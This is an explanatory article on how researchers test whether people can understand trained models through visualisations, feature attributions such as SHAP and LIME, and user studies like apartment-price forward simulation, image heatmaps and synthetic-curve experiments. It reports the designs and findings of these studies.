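# Assessing whether people can understand a trained model with visualisations, feature attributions and pattern finding

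## What it means to understand a trained model, and how that is measured

Interpretability is the degree to which a given person can understand how a machine-learning model produces its outputs. Research in explainable AI (XAI) aims to increase it by producing explanations, which are charts, heatmaps, labels or texts that show how a model works or why it gave a particular output. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017), an early attempt to organise the field's evaluations, defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present "in understandable terms to a human".

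Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who needs it. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) lists mortgage applicants, clinicians, regulators, accident investigators and courts among those who may want one. An applicant wants the reasons for one refusal (a local explanation), while a regulator who must approve the system needs an account of the whole model (a global explanation). An explanation that satisfies the engineers may satisfy neither. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical hand-off in which engineers deliver a ranked list of influential variables and believe they have given a transparent rationale, while the decision-makers want to know how the prediction would change if they intervened.

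### One model and three kinds of tool

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census Income* (1996) is a dataset often used for practice. It holds records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, each with 14 features, or input variables, such as age, education, marital status, weekly working hours and capital gains. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

A model for this task is a mathematical function that takes one person's features and returns a score. A training program, rather than a person, sets the function's rules. It repeatedly compares the model's scores with the known incomes and changes the model to reduce the errors. The trained model is the function that exists when the program stops. In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) trained a model made of 500 decision trees. Each tree applies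 up to six yes-or-no tests to the person's features and returns a number, and the model adds up the 500 numbers.

A neural network does the same job with layers of small units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. The output is the unit's activation for that person. The next layer takes these activations as its inputs, and so on until the last layer produces the score. A reader can inspect every weight but will learn very little from a long list of them.

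Someone who wants to know what such a model does can visualise the data or the model's behaviour. One common visualisation, the partial dependence plot, varies a single feature while the rest of a person's record stays fixed, and draws the resulting scores as a line. *The What-If Tool* (2019) presents such plots for two income models. In a linear model, the score moved in one direction as capital gains grew. A neural network had learned a stranger pattern, in which small capital gains indicated a lower income and large ones a high income.

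A feature attribution measures only how much each feature contributed to one output. Lundberg and colleagues illustrate SHAP with a toy model of disease risk that has two features, fever and cough. The model assigns a risk of 80 to a person with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, so its average over the four combinations is 20. For a person with both, SHAP divides the 60 points above the average between the two symptoms. Learning of the fever first raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, so fever gets 20 points and cough gets the remaining 40. If one learns of the cough first, the shares swap. SHAP averages over the two orders and gives each symptom 30 points.

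With more features, the attribution of feature i is still the average of f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) over all orderings of the features, where S is the set of features that come before i and f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The attributions always add up to the actual output minus the average output. For one person in the census data, *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021) reports that a very high level of education contributed most to an above-average score, followed by being married. Averaging the size of each feature's attributions over everyone in the data gives a feature-importance chart.

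The remaining kind of help is a pattern that a program finds across many outputs or inside the network. Lundberg and colleagues computed attributions for 2,000 people from the census and used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar attributions. The members of each group got their scores for similar reasons. Clustering the raw records would have meant comparing dollars with years of schooling, whereas attributions are all in the same unit as the model's output. Inside a neural network, programs search for internal features, which are units or combinations of units whose activations rise for some recognisable kind of input. A simple, made-up example is a unit that is active only for self-employed people.

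### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness, called correctness or fidelity in some papers, is how accurately an explanation reflects what drives the model. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

Feature attributions can add up to the right total and still be unfaithful to the model. Lundberg and colleagues change their toy model so that a cough adds 10 points of risk by itself, which makes cough more important. Yet an older attribution method, which follows only the order in which the tree splits on features, lowers cough's attribution from 40 points to 25. A reader couldn't detect this error from a bar chart of the attributions.

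Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, deliberately produced convincing but false explanations. They showed 200 online participants jagged curves and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the curve contained a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). The rest of the curve varied at random and had peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap drawn over the curve to know where to look. The researchers wrote the rule themselves instead of training a network, so they knew exactly which stretch a faithful heatmap should highlight.

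One group saw heatmaps centred on the decisive stretch. For the other groups, the researchers slid the highlighted region sideways to cover only 85%, 70% or 55% of that stretch, keeping its colours and smoothness the same. At 55%, participants predicted the class correctly 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Because every group saw a heatmap, we cannot tell from this experiment whether the shifted heatmaps misled people or just gave them no usable information.

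The opposite failure, an explanation that is true but unreadable, is easy to produce. A complete printout of the income model of Lundberg and colleagues would be an example. A tree six questions deep has up to 63 branching points, so the model's 500 trees have up to 31,500 branching points. The printout would be perfectly faithful, since it is the model, but no reader could use it to say why a particular person got a particular score.

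### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts do their real work using the explanation. For example, doctors diagnose patients, and the researcher checks whether they catch more errors. The natural comparison is with explanations that other people write for the same task. A good result is strong evidence that the tool helps these experts with this work, but the evaluation takes a great deal of expert time and does not show that the tool would help in another profession. A good result may not even show that anyone understood the model because, as Baer and colleagues point out about earlier experiments, a change in trust or reliance can also change how well people and AI perform together.

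A human-grounded evaluation tests real people on a simplified task. Lay participants are cheaper and more numerous than radiologists, and the researcher can control the task's complexity or the time allowed. This suits general questions, such as which form of explanation people understand fastest. How well the results apply to a hospital depends on whether the simplified task keeps the essential part of the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim list identifying that part among the field's open problems.

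Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A program computes a proxy for the quality of the explanation, such as how few features it mentions, or how much the model's output changes when the features it ranks highest are deleted. The deletion score can give evidence about faithfulness, which nobody can judge by looking at a heatmap, but it cannot establish that a person learns anything. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such scores most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the proxy, but they also accept them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Baer and colleagues note that different measures of faithfulness can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

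Doshi-Velez and Kim conclude that a paper's claim should match its type of evaluation. A paper that reports only a computed score can claim only a better score. If it claims that doctors will understand the model, it should test this with doctors, or at least with people doing something close to what doctors do.

The experiment with the curves is a rare direct test of whether computed scores match people's performance, and they matched only partly. People's predictions got clearly worse when the overlap fell from 100% to 70%, but a further fall to 55% made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether users benefit when a method gains a few points of faithfulness over its rival.

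### What researchers ask people to do

The review *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) examined 97 papers with user studies and sorted what they measured into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. There are several ways to test for understanding or for the effects it should have.

In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is right. In counterfactual simulation, the person works out what would have to change in the input to get a different output. In error detection, the person tries to notice when the model has made a mistake. Experiments with apartment-price models have found that people who can predict a model's output are not necessarily good at catching its mistakes.

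Appropriate reliance means following the model when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A study has to measure both, because a person who accepts every output will always follow the model when it is right. Baer and colleagues cite several studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was correct, and others in which explanations reduced this overreliance.

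Researchers can also ask people to describe the rule in their own words, or to rate how well they understand the model. Baer and colleagues did both, and also tested forward simulation.

| Overlap of heatmap with the decisive stretch | Average share of outputs predicted correctly | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
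| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Even a perfect heatmap helped only some people. In the 100% group, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the outputs correctly, while many of the others stayed near chance. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule; nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without forming a correct idea of the AI, or they may have known the rule but failed to put it into words, since a bump in an abstract curve is hard to describe. Either way, a study that tests only whether people can predict outputs, or only whether they can name the rule, would misjudge some participants.

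Self-ratings were a worse measure of understanding. Participants rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. The five ratings agreed well with one another, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.83, but on average none had a correlation with prediction accuracy above 0.24. The correlations with accuracy were between 0.28 and 0.43 when the heatmaps were fully correct, but mostly fell to around zero when they were less correct. The ratings therefore gave hardly any warning when the explanations were bad, which is when a warning would have been useful, because people who cannot check a heatmap against the model cannot tell that they have misunderstood.

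Asking people what seems natural has a similar limit. Lundberg and colleagues showed the fever-and-cough tree to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points however they saw fit. The most common answer was the equal split that SHAP gives. This is evidence that SHAP's split seems plausible to people, but it does not establish whether SHAP charts help anyone predict the output of a model with 500 trees.

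### How often researchers test explanations on people

Papers on explainable AI seldom test their explanations with people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report finding 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a large database of research literature. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested tests with people. The team read those and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 109 had tested nobody and 128 had run some kind of human evaluation, which is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers. Suh had expected 30 or 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

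The 0.7% is best read as a minimum. The search looked for "human" or "user" next to words such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Suh and colleagues concede that the search may be quite inaccurate, but say that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five involved users and one in three offered only anecdotes. The share depends heavily on which papers one counts, but even among the 237 on-topic papers whose wording suggested tests with people, only 54% had run any.

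The existing studies are often weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not say how many people took part. Many asked participants little more than whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 170 of 206 peer-reviewed papers with user studies gave no reason for their sample size.

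Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, argue from such findings that studies with people are the way to learn whether a method has any value, because explainable AI is meant to meet people's needs. They analysed 607 papers that contained user studies and found that most lacked a comparison with a baseline or with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. Without a placebo, researchers cannot separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of seeing something that looks helpful. The paper calls for higher standards in user studies and less reliance on computed scores. Research practice has been slow to change. Srinivas, in *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, describes a survey of papers at three leading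 machine-learning conferences in which most proposed new methods and very few dealt with applications, evaluation or definitions.

There is a strong case for more and better user studies, but computed scores are still needed. Participants can show what they took from an explanation, but not whether it was true of the model. Baer and colleagues could tell participants who understood from those who had learned the wrong rule only because the researchers had written the correct rule themselves.

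## Predicting a model's output from its explanation

Researchers also know a model's exact rule when the model is simple enough to write on the screen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) used such a model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* to test the common belief that people understand a model better, and use it more wisely, when it has few features and visible workings. In four experiments, 3,800 people priced New York apartments with the model's help. The team preregistered its hypotheses, recording them before it collected any data.

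### Apartment prices with the formula shown or hidden

The apartments came from sales on Manhattan's Upper West Side between 2013 and 2015. Each had eight features: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. A linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results, predicted the price from only two of them:

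price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

For a one-bathroom apartment of 750 square feet, this gives $840,000. A second regression used all eight features. The researchers kept the three numbers in the formula above, fitted numbers for the other six features, and picked ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same price to the nearest $100,000. Participants therefore saw the same apartments with the same predicted prices. Only the presentation varied, with the model using either two features or eight and its formula either shown (clear) or hidden (black box).

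For their first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 1,250 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Four groups each saw a different version of the model, and a fifth group had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the real sale prices, and then moved to twelve new ones. They guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. The table shows the reported averages for the ten ordinary test apartments.

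| Version of the model | Error in guessing the model's price | Distance of own estimate from the model's price | Error of own estimate against the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
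| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

The short formula made the model's prices much easier to predict, but people who saw all eight numbers in the long formula guessed the prices worse than people who saw no formula. This suggests that showing the formula helps only when it is short enough for people to use.

Being better able to simulate the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The team had expected participants with the clear two-feature model to stay closer to its prices than those with the eight-feature black box, but both groups' estimates were almost equally far from their model's prices. Following the model more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate on these apartments than the average participant.

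The researchers chose the last two apartments to produce predictions that were far too high. The formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however small the apartment, so it overprices apartments with too many bathrooms for their size. Apartment 11 had one bedroom and two bathrooms in 750 square feet. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model priced it at $1.19 million. Apartment 12, which the researchers invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, and the model priced it at about $1.5 million.

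People who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price for apartment 12 than people with a black box did, although the researchers had suspected they would be better at noticing these mistakes. For apartment 11, the groups' estimates did not differ significantly in their distance from the model's, but people who could see the formula made larger errors against the real sale price. People with no model estimated that price more accurately than people with one.

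A second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided all prices by ten to bring them near typical American levels. The results for simulation, following the model and apartment 12 showed the same pattern, so unfamiliar Manhattan prices were not the cause.

### Why the third experiment came out differently

An estimate can be close to the model's price for two reasons: the person moved towards the model, or had much the same price in mind already. The third experiment separated these with a measure called weight of advice:

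weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's price − first estimate|

The measure is 0 for someone who keeps their first price, 0.5 for someone who moves halfway to the model's price and 1 for someone who adopts the model's price. To calculate it, the researchers asked 1,000 people to price all twelve apartments before seeing any model and then revise each price with the model in view, without asking them to guess the model's output.

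The average was 0.64 for the clear two-feature model and 0.60 for the eight-feature black box, not a significant difference. Another group, told that its advice came from a "human expert", averaged 0.61. The appendix reports that both clear groups averaged 0.64, against 0.55 and 0.60 for the black boxes, and that this difference is significant when the groups are pooled. The pooled difference is also significant in the first experiment, but in the opposite direction, with people staying slightly further from a clear model. Because the effect changes direction between experiments, it is weak evidence that a visible formula makes people follow a model.

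This time, people with a clear model were no worse at correcting the two inflated prices. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, participants gave their own estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. People who could read the short formula guessed the inflated price accurately, so they had a high number in front of them. People with a black box seem to have assumed the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed lower. In the third experiment, the screen showed the participant's own first estimate instead.

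The other suggested cause is information overload, in which a formula puts so much detail on the screen that people overlook the three bathrooms. Participants in the third experiment had studied each apartment before a formula appeared.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, so participants had no earlier guess to anchor on. All 800 participants saw the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box. Half of them also saw a message saying that the apartments with unusual layouts might be outliers. The two traps this time were apartment 12 again and an even stranger apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet.

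| Average estimate | 726 square feet | 350 square feet |
|---|---|---|
| Model's price | $1.52 million | $1.14 million |
| Clear, no message | $1.43 million | $1.03 million |
| Black box, no message | $1.32 million | $0.92 million |
| Clear, with message | $1.27 million | $0.89 million |
| Black box, with message | $1.27 million | $0.84 million |

Without the message, people with the clear model again stayed closer to the inflated prices, by about $110,000 for each apartment. They had made no guess, so anchoring on one cannot fully explain the gap. With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was no longer significant for the smaller one.

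This result fits the overload account, in which the formula takes attention away from the apartment and the warning brings it back, but does not prove it. The researchers did not record where people looked or what they were thinking, and a warning could also work by making people doubt a formula they had found reassuring. Designers of pricing tools can use the result whichever explanation is right. The paper suggests flagging unusual cases automatically, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the formula until someone wants to see it.

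These results come from lay people who spent a short session with one linear model. Participants with the two-feature version could also see six features that the model ignored, and nobody told them that adding those features would hardly improve it. Some may have followed the model's predictions less closely for that reason.

### Heatmaps and other explanations of images

An image classifier has too many weights to write out as a readable formula, so people have to infer its rule from examples. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a forward-simulation test of how well they do this. Participants studied five images together with the model's outputs and heatmaps, then predicted its output for seven new images. They repeated this twice with fresh images. The new images came without heatmaps, because a heatmap can give the answer away. If heatmaps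 always looked different for one of the classes, for example, people could score perfectly without learning anything about the model.

A method's usefulness score is people's accuracy after training with its heatmaps, divided by their accuracy after training on the same images without heatmaps. A score above 1 means the heatmaps helped. The researchers tested six attribution methods and a placebo that mapped whatever stands out to the eye in the image. They recruited 1,150 people and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per condition.

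In one task, the model separated wolves from huskies by the background, such as snow or grass. It misclassified half of the images people saw, so being able to tell the animals apart did not help them predict its output. Another task used leaves from two plant families that a lay person cannot tell apart by shape. The last task used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused, and half of its outputs were again wrong. The table gives the percentage of outputs that people predicted correctly in the final test.

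| Explanation during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Placebo | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |

Grad-CAM, which colours broad regions of the image, helped a lot with the wolves. The plain gradient method scores each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would alter the output. Over all three tests, it was among the weakest methods for the wolves but tied for the best on the leaves with SmoothGrad, which averages such maps over noisy copies of the image. For the foxes, no method was significantly better than showing no heatmap. The placebo makes the successes more convincing because it showed that they did not come merely from having something colourful to look at.

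Colin and colleagues think heatmaps failed on the fox task because a heatmap shows where the decisive part of the image is but not what about that part matters. A person understands immediately if the heatmap highlights snow, but if it highlights the ears of both species, they still don't know whether the model responds to the ears' width, tips or fur. The researchers calculated how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more similar. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it depends heavily on the fox task, where the similarity was high for every method and none of them worked.

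They also found that a computed faithfulness score, based on deleting the highest-ranked pixels, did not predict which methods would help people. On the two tasks where heatmaps helped, some of the methods with the best scores were the least useful.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) kept the explanations in view during the test and asked people to choose between them. It reported 19 studies with 50 participants each. In the main task, a participant saw a photograph of a bird and four heatmaps, each showing the model's evidence for a different species, with the species names removed. The participant picked the species the model had predicted and also the correct species. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on either question.

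With Grad-CAM, people identified the model's prediction 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. With a model called BagNet, the figures were 50.4% and 30.0%, although BagNet should be the easiest model to predict. It adds up the evidence in each heatmap and chooses the species with the highest total, so participants only have to find the reddest map. The heatmaps are faithful by construction, but those of rival species looked too similar for people to tell which one the model had chosen.

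The heatmaps were of little use for catching errors. People shown Grad-CAM heatmaps identified the correct species in 71.2% of cases when the model was right, but in only 26.4% when it was wrong. In a separate task, they judged whether to believe a single prediction shown with its heatmap. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that explanations lead people to trust even wrong outputs. But no group judged the predictions without heatmaps, so people may have been inclined to believe the model even without them.

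HIVE also covered models that justify an output by matching parts of the image to small patches, or prototypes, from the training images. Participants found the correct species even less often with these models. In cases where the model was right, they found it 54.5% of the time for ProtoPNet and 33.8% for ProtoTree. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the test did not reflect how such models work, because it sorted the prototypes by class and hid their activations. It also considers HIVE's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities unreliable. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because people in pilot studies could not cope with the originals. ProtoTree takes up to ten decisions to reach an output, and participants made only the last two. The scores therefore apply to the simplified versions and don't show whether anyone could use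 the full ones.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, decided against forward simulation because lay people had found it very hard in an earlier study. Instead, they asked participants only which attributes of an image were relevant to the model. To know the right answers, they generated pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks, one with its legs drawn in and the other with its legs stretched out. In pictures where the legs were ambiguous, the animal's colour helped to predict the class. The shape of the blocks also correlated with the class when the legs were clear. The background and the animal's posture were unrelated to the class.

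A network may not use every cue in its training data, so the team changed one attribute at a time and counted how often the trained network's output flipped. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of outputs, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. The team treated legs, colour and shape as relevant, but not background, because changing the shape pushed the output in a fairly consistent direction, while the background's effect was random.

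Each of the 240 participants saw one of three displays. The simplest used only the network's outputs. It was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, sorted from the ones the network most confidently assigned to one animal to the ones it most confidently assigned to the other. The second showed counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture that the network would score differently. The network turns a picture into a list of numbers z and computes its score as w·z + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Adding αw to z raises the score by α(w·w). This network can also run backwards, so it can turn the altered list into a picture that shows the viewer what changed. The third display highlighted regions of example pictures to show automatically found concepts, which are patterns in the network's activations.

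The 192 people who remained after exclusions classified 80.8% of the attributes correctly with the simple grid, 84.5% with counterfactuals and about 32% with concepts. The first two figures do not differ significantly. Guessing would have given 50%, so the concept display misled people. About four in five of those who used it thought that the background mattered, and more than half missed that the legs did. Many had expected a relevant feature to be highlighted on its own, but the highlighting often covered the entire animal, so they could not tell whether its colour, shape or posture mattered.

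Counterfactuals helped more people notice the colour (82.3%, against 59.2% with the grid), but fewer people correctly dismissed the background (79.0% against 95.8%), and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The background changed very slightly in the generated pictures, and some viewers took this to mean that it mattered. Sixt and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to beat the grid. Without the grid as a baseline, the 84.5% for counterfactuals would have looked like a success.

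### Curves that leave nothing to intuition

The image studies compare whole methods, which differ in more than faithfulness. Their heatmaps can be blotchy or speckled, and can cover anything from a few pixels to half the image. Colin and colleagues found no link between faithfulness and usefulness, but these differences could have hidden one. People can also predict the model's output despite a bad heatmap if they recognise what is in the picture. Baer and colleagues used jagged curves and shifted heatmaps in their experiment to remove both problems.

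The data were synthetic because nobody knows the fully correct explanation for a real network, so nobody can set a heatmap to be exactly 70% correct. Errors in the network, the attribution method and the faithfulness score would also have mixed with the effect on people. The researchers generated a random walk of 200 points and added the decisive peak or valley to 30 neighbouring points at a random position. The heatmap showed where to look but not whether a peak or a valley was there, so it could stay on the screen during the test without giving the answer away.

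Participants first made 20 practice predictions with feedback on the AI's actual answer, then 20 without feedback. In the second set, average accuracy was 69.0% with fully correct heatmaps and 52.5% with heatmaps at 55% overlap. The heatmaps' looks and complexity were held constant, so their faithfulness mattered. The group with fully correct heatmaps was already reliably above chance by the seventh practice curve, while no other group reached that point during practice.

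The comparison between 100 and 85% was inconclusive. The researchers had decided beforehand that a loss of ten percentage points, or two extra mistakes in 20, would be large enough to matter. The measured loss was 6.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 to a gain of 1.7, so the data are compatible with no harm and with harm well above the threshold. Between 70 and 55%, the loss was 1.9 points, and the test ruled out a loss of ten points.

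The uncertainty comes from how widely people's scores varied. The team had planned its group sizes for a standard deviation of 17.3 points, but with fully correct heatmaps it was 23.7. In the 70% and 55% groups, nobody predicted more than 75% of the curves correctly. Less faithful heatmaps reduced the number of people who worked out the AI's rule, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Some people may never have understood how to read the display. When asked for the AI's rule, 23 people across all groups described only the coloured regions, not the curve beneath them.

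### From predicting to understanding

Colin and colleagues argue that we understand a model's rules if we can use them to predict its output correctly. They start from the linear model, which people call interpretable because they can hold its workings in mind. They take holding the workings in mind to mean being able to say what the model will output for a new input.

Good predictions show that a person has a rule that agrees with the model on the test inputs, but it may not be the model's rule, because several rules may give the same outputs on those inputs. In the apartment example, a participant with the black box might decide that the model's price is $90,000 plus $1,000 per square foot. This is exactly right for an apartment with one bathroom, because $350,000 minus $260,000 is $90,000. Eight of the ten practice apartments and seven of the ten ordinary test apartments had one bathroom.

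On those ten test apartments, this participant's predictions would differ from the model's prices by $105,000 on average, before rounding. That is no worse than the average error of $132,000 among people who could see the formula. By the usual score, this participant understands the model as well as they do, despite believing that it ignores bathrooms, one of only two features it uses. Apartment 12 would reveal the mistake, because the participant's rule gives $816,000 for it and the model gives $1,516,000.

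Forward simulation is therefore only as informative as its test inputs. If they all resemble the training examples, a participant with a wrong rule can still pass. The wolf task was stricter because the model misclassified half of the images, and a participant who believed that the model recognised the animals would have failed on those. In the curve experiment, the simulated AI was always right, so participants could do well by learning to tell the two kinds of curve apart, without forming any idea of how the AI worked.

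Asking people to state the rule is a useful but imperfect check. Some people predicted the curves well but described a wrong rule, while others described the correct rule but predicted poorly. In the 85% group, 17 people named the correct rule, but only eight of them predicted at least 80% of the curves correctly, compared with 12 of the 14 who named it in the group with fully correct heatmaps. Some of the other nine may have known what to look for but looked in the wrong place because the heatmap was slightly inaccurate. Others may have got credit for an answer that merely mentioned peaks. A low score in forward simulation can therefore reflect a bad heatmap as well as a failure to understand.

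Baer and colleagues make a more modest claim than Colin and colleagues, treating prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. They also treat it as a minimum requirement for an explanation, because one that cannot help people predict a simple model's output under ideal conditions is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. Sixt and colleagues require even less of participants, who can correctly mark colour as relevant without knowing which colour goes with which animal.

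In the apartment experiments, the people who best predicted the model's output were not the best at catching its mistakes. This does not settle the case against prediction as a test of understanding, because the two tasks need different knowledge. With the formula on the screen, anyone who can multiply can calculate a price of about $1.5 million for apartment 12. To doubt that figure, they also have to notice the odd layout and have some idea of what buyers would pay for a third bathroom in a small apartment.

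## Feature-importance charts in the hands of data scientists

The people who priced apartments with a model's help were lay people using a formula they had just seen for the first time. Data scientists build models for a living and know the common ways data go wrong. Many check a model by looking at a feature-importance chart, often one that shows Shapley values. What they can learn from the chart depends on how the program calculates the bars.

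### Calculating a Shapley value

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. In a model, the features are the players, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one person and its average output. The 30 points that SHAP gave to each of fever and cough were Shapley values, averaged over the orders in which one can learn of the symptoms.

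Take a made-up income model that gives one person a score of 0.70. Its expected output depends on what is known about her:

| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Education | 0.40 |
| Age | 0.30 |
| Education and age | 0.70 |

Education adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.40 if it comes after age, so its Shapley value is 0.30. Age adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes after education, so its Shapley value is 0.20. Together they account for the 0.50 difference between the average output and this person's score. Alone, the two features would add only 0.30 in total. The other 0.20 comes from their combination, and the Shapley values split it equally between them. A bar chart of the two Shapley values doesn't show how much of each comes from the combination.

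Now suppose the dataset records education twice, as the name of a degree and as years of schooling, and the program infers absent features from those present. Each copy of education can be fully inferred from the other, so whichever is added second contributes nothing. The three features can be added in six orders. Age comes first in two of them and contributes 0.10. In the other four, it follows at least one copy of education and contributes 0.30. Its average rises to about 0.23, while each copy of education averages about 0.13. Age now has the longest bar, although neither the person nor her score has changed.

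The copies share the credit even if the model uses only one of them, because the program measures what each feature reveals about the output. A program can instead fill in absent features with values from other people's records, regardless of the known features. The copy that the model uses then gets all of education's credit, and the other gets none. However, the program may run the model on impossible combinations, such as a doctorate and eight years of schooling. Readers can't tell from the bars on a chart which method the program used.

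### SHAP, LIME and generalised additive models

The 14 features of the census data can be put in more than 87 billion orders. Even if order is ignored, there are 16,384 combinations of known features, and each additional feature doubles that number. SHAP therefore approximates the values from a sample of combinations, as Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*. The SHAP software has a faster routine for models made of decision trees.

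LIME, an attribution method from 2016, makes many altered versions of one person's record, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the outputs, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original. The formula's coefficients estimate how fast the output changes as each feature changes. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between the model's output for that person and its average output, so LIME and SHAP can disagree about the same feature even when both are calculated correctly.

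A generalised additive model (GAM) needs no separate explanation method. Its score is a sum of curves, each of which depends on one feature:

score = constant + f₁(age) + f₂(education) + f₃(weekly hours) + …

Each curve can take any shape the data support, and a reader can look up a person's age on the age curve to see exactly what it adds to the score. The model consists of these curves, so a plot of them represents it faithfully. However, a model of this form cannot represent an effect of education that depends on age. On many datasets this limitation reduces accuracy only a little.

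### Eleven data scientists and a spike at age 38

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether data scientists could use such charts to find problems in a model. They first interviewed six data scientists about what goes wrong in their daily work, and chose six common problems. Then they gave 11 others at a large technology company a version of the census data, a trained model and a set of charts. Six had a GAM with its curves, and the other five had a similarly accurate model made of decision trees, with SHAP charts.

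The researchers planted four of the problems in the data and raised the other two only through questions.

| Problem | How participants met it | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled missing values | Age replaced by 38 for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | Federal employees listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Education recorded in two ways | 3 of 11 |
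| Arbitrary categories | Weekly hours cut into four wide bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data that go out of date | Question about using the 1994 model today | 10 of 11 |
| Too few cases to debug from | Question about improving the model from 20 errors | 8 of 11 |

Kaur and colleagues report that participants found an average of 2.5 problems each. This overstates how well they did, because most of the finds came from the two problems raised through questions. The 11 participants made 11 finds across the four planted problems, an average of one each. The marking was also lenient, since any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests counted as a find. Yet participants rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

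The missing values are the clearest case. The researchers filled in missing ages with the average, 38, as careless analysts often do, but only for people earning more than $50,000. The model therefore learned that being 38 is a sign of a high income, and the charts showed a spike at that age. One participant noticed the spike and wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

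The chart correctly showed this participant that the model favoured 38-year-olds, but the participant did not ask whether that was sensible. Others accepted numbers they could not interpret because they supposed that SHAP must be doing something right if it was popular. Two people instead largely stopped using the charts when they found them unclear.

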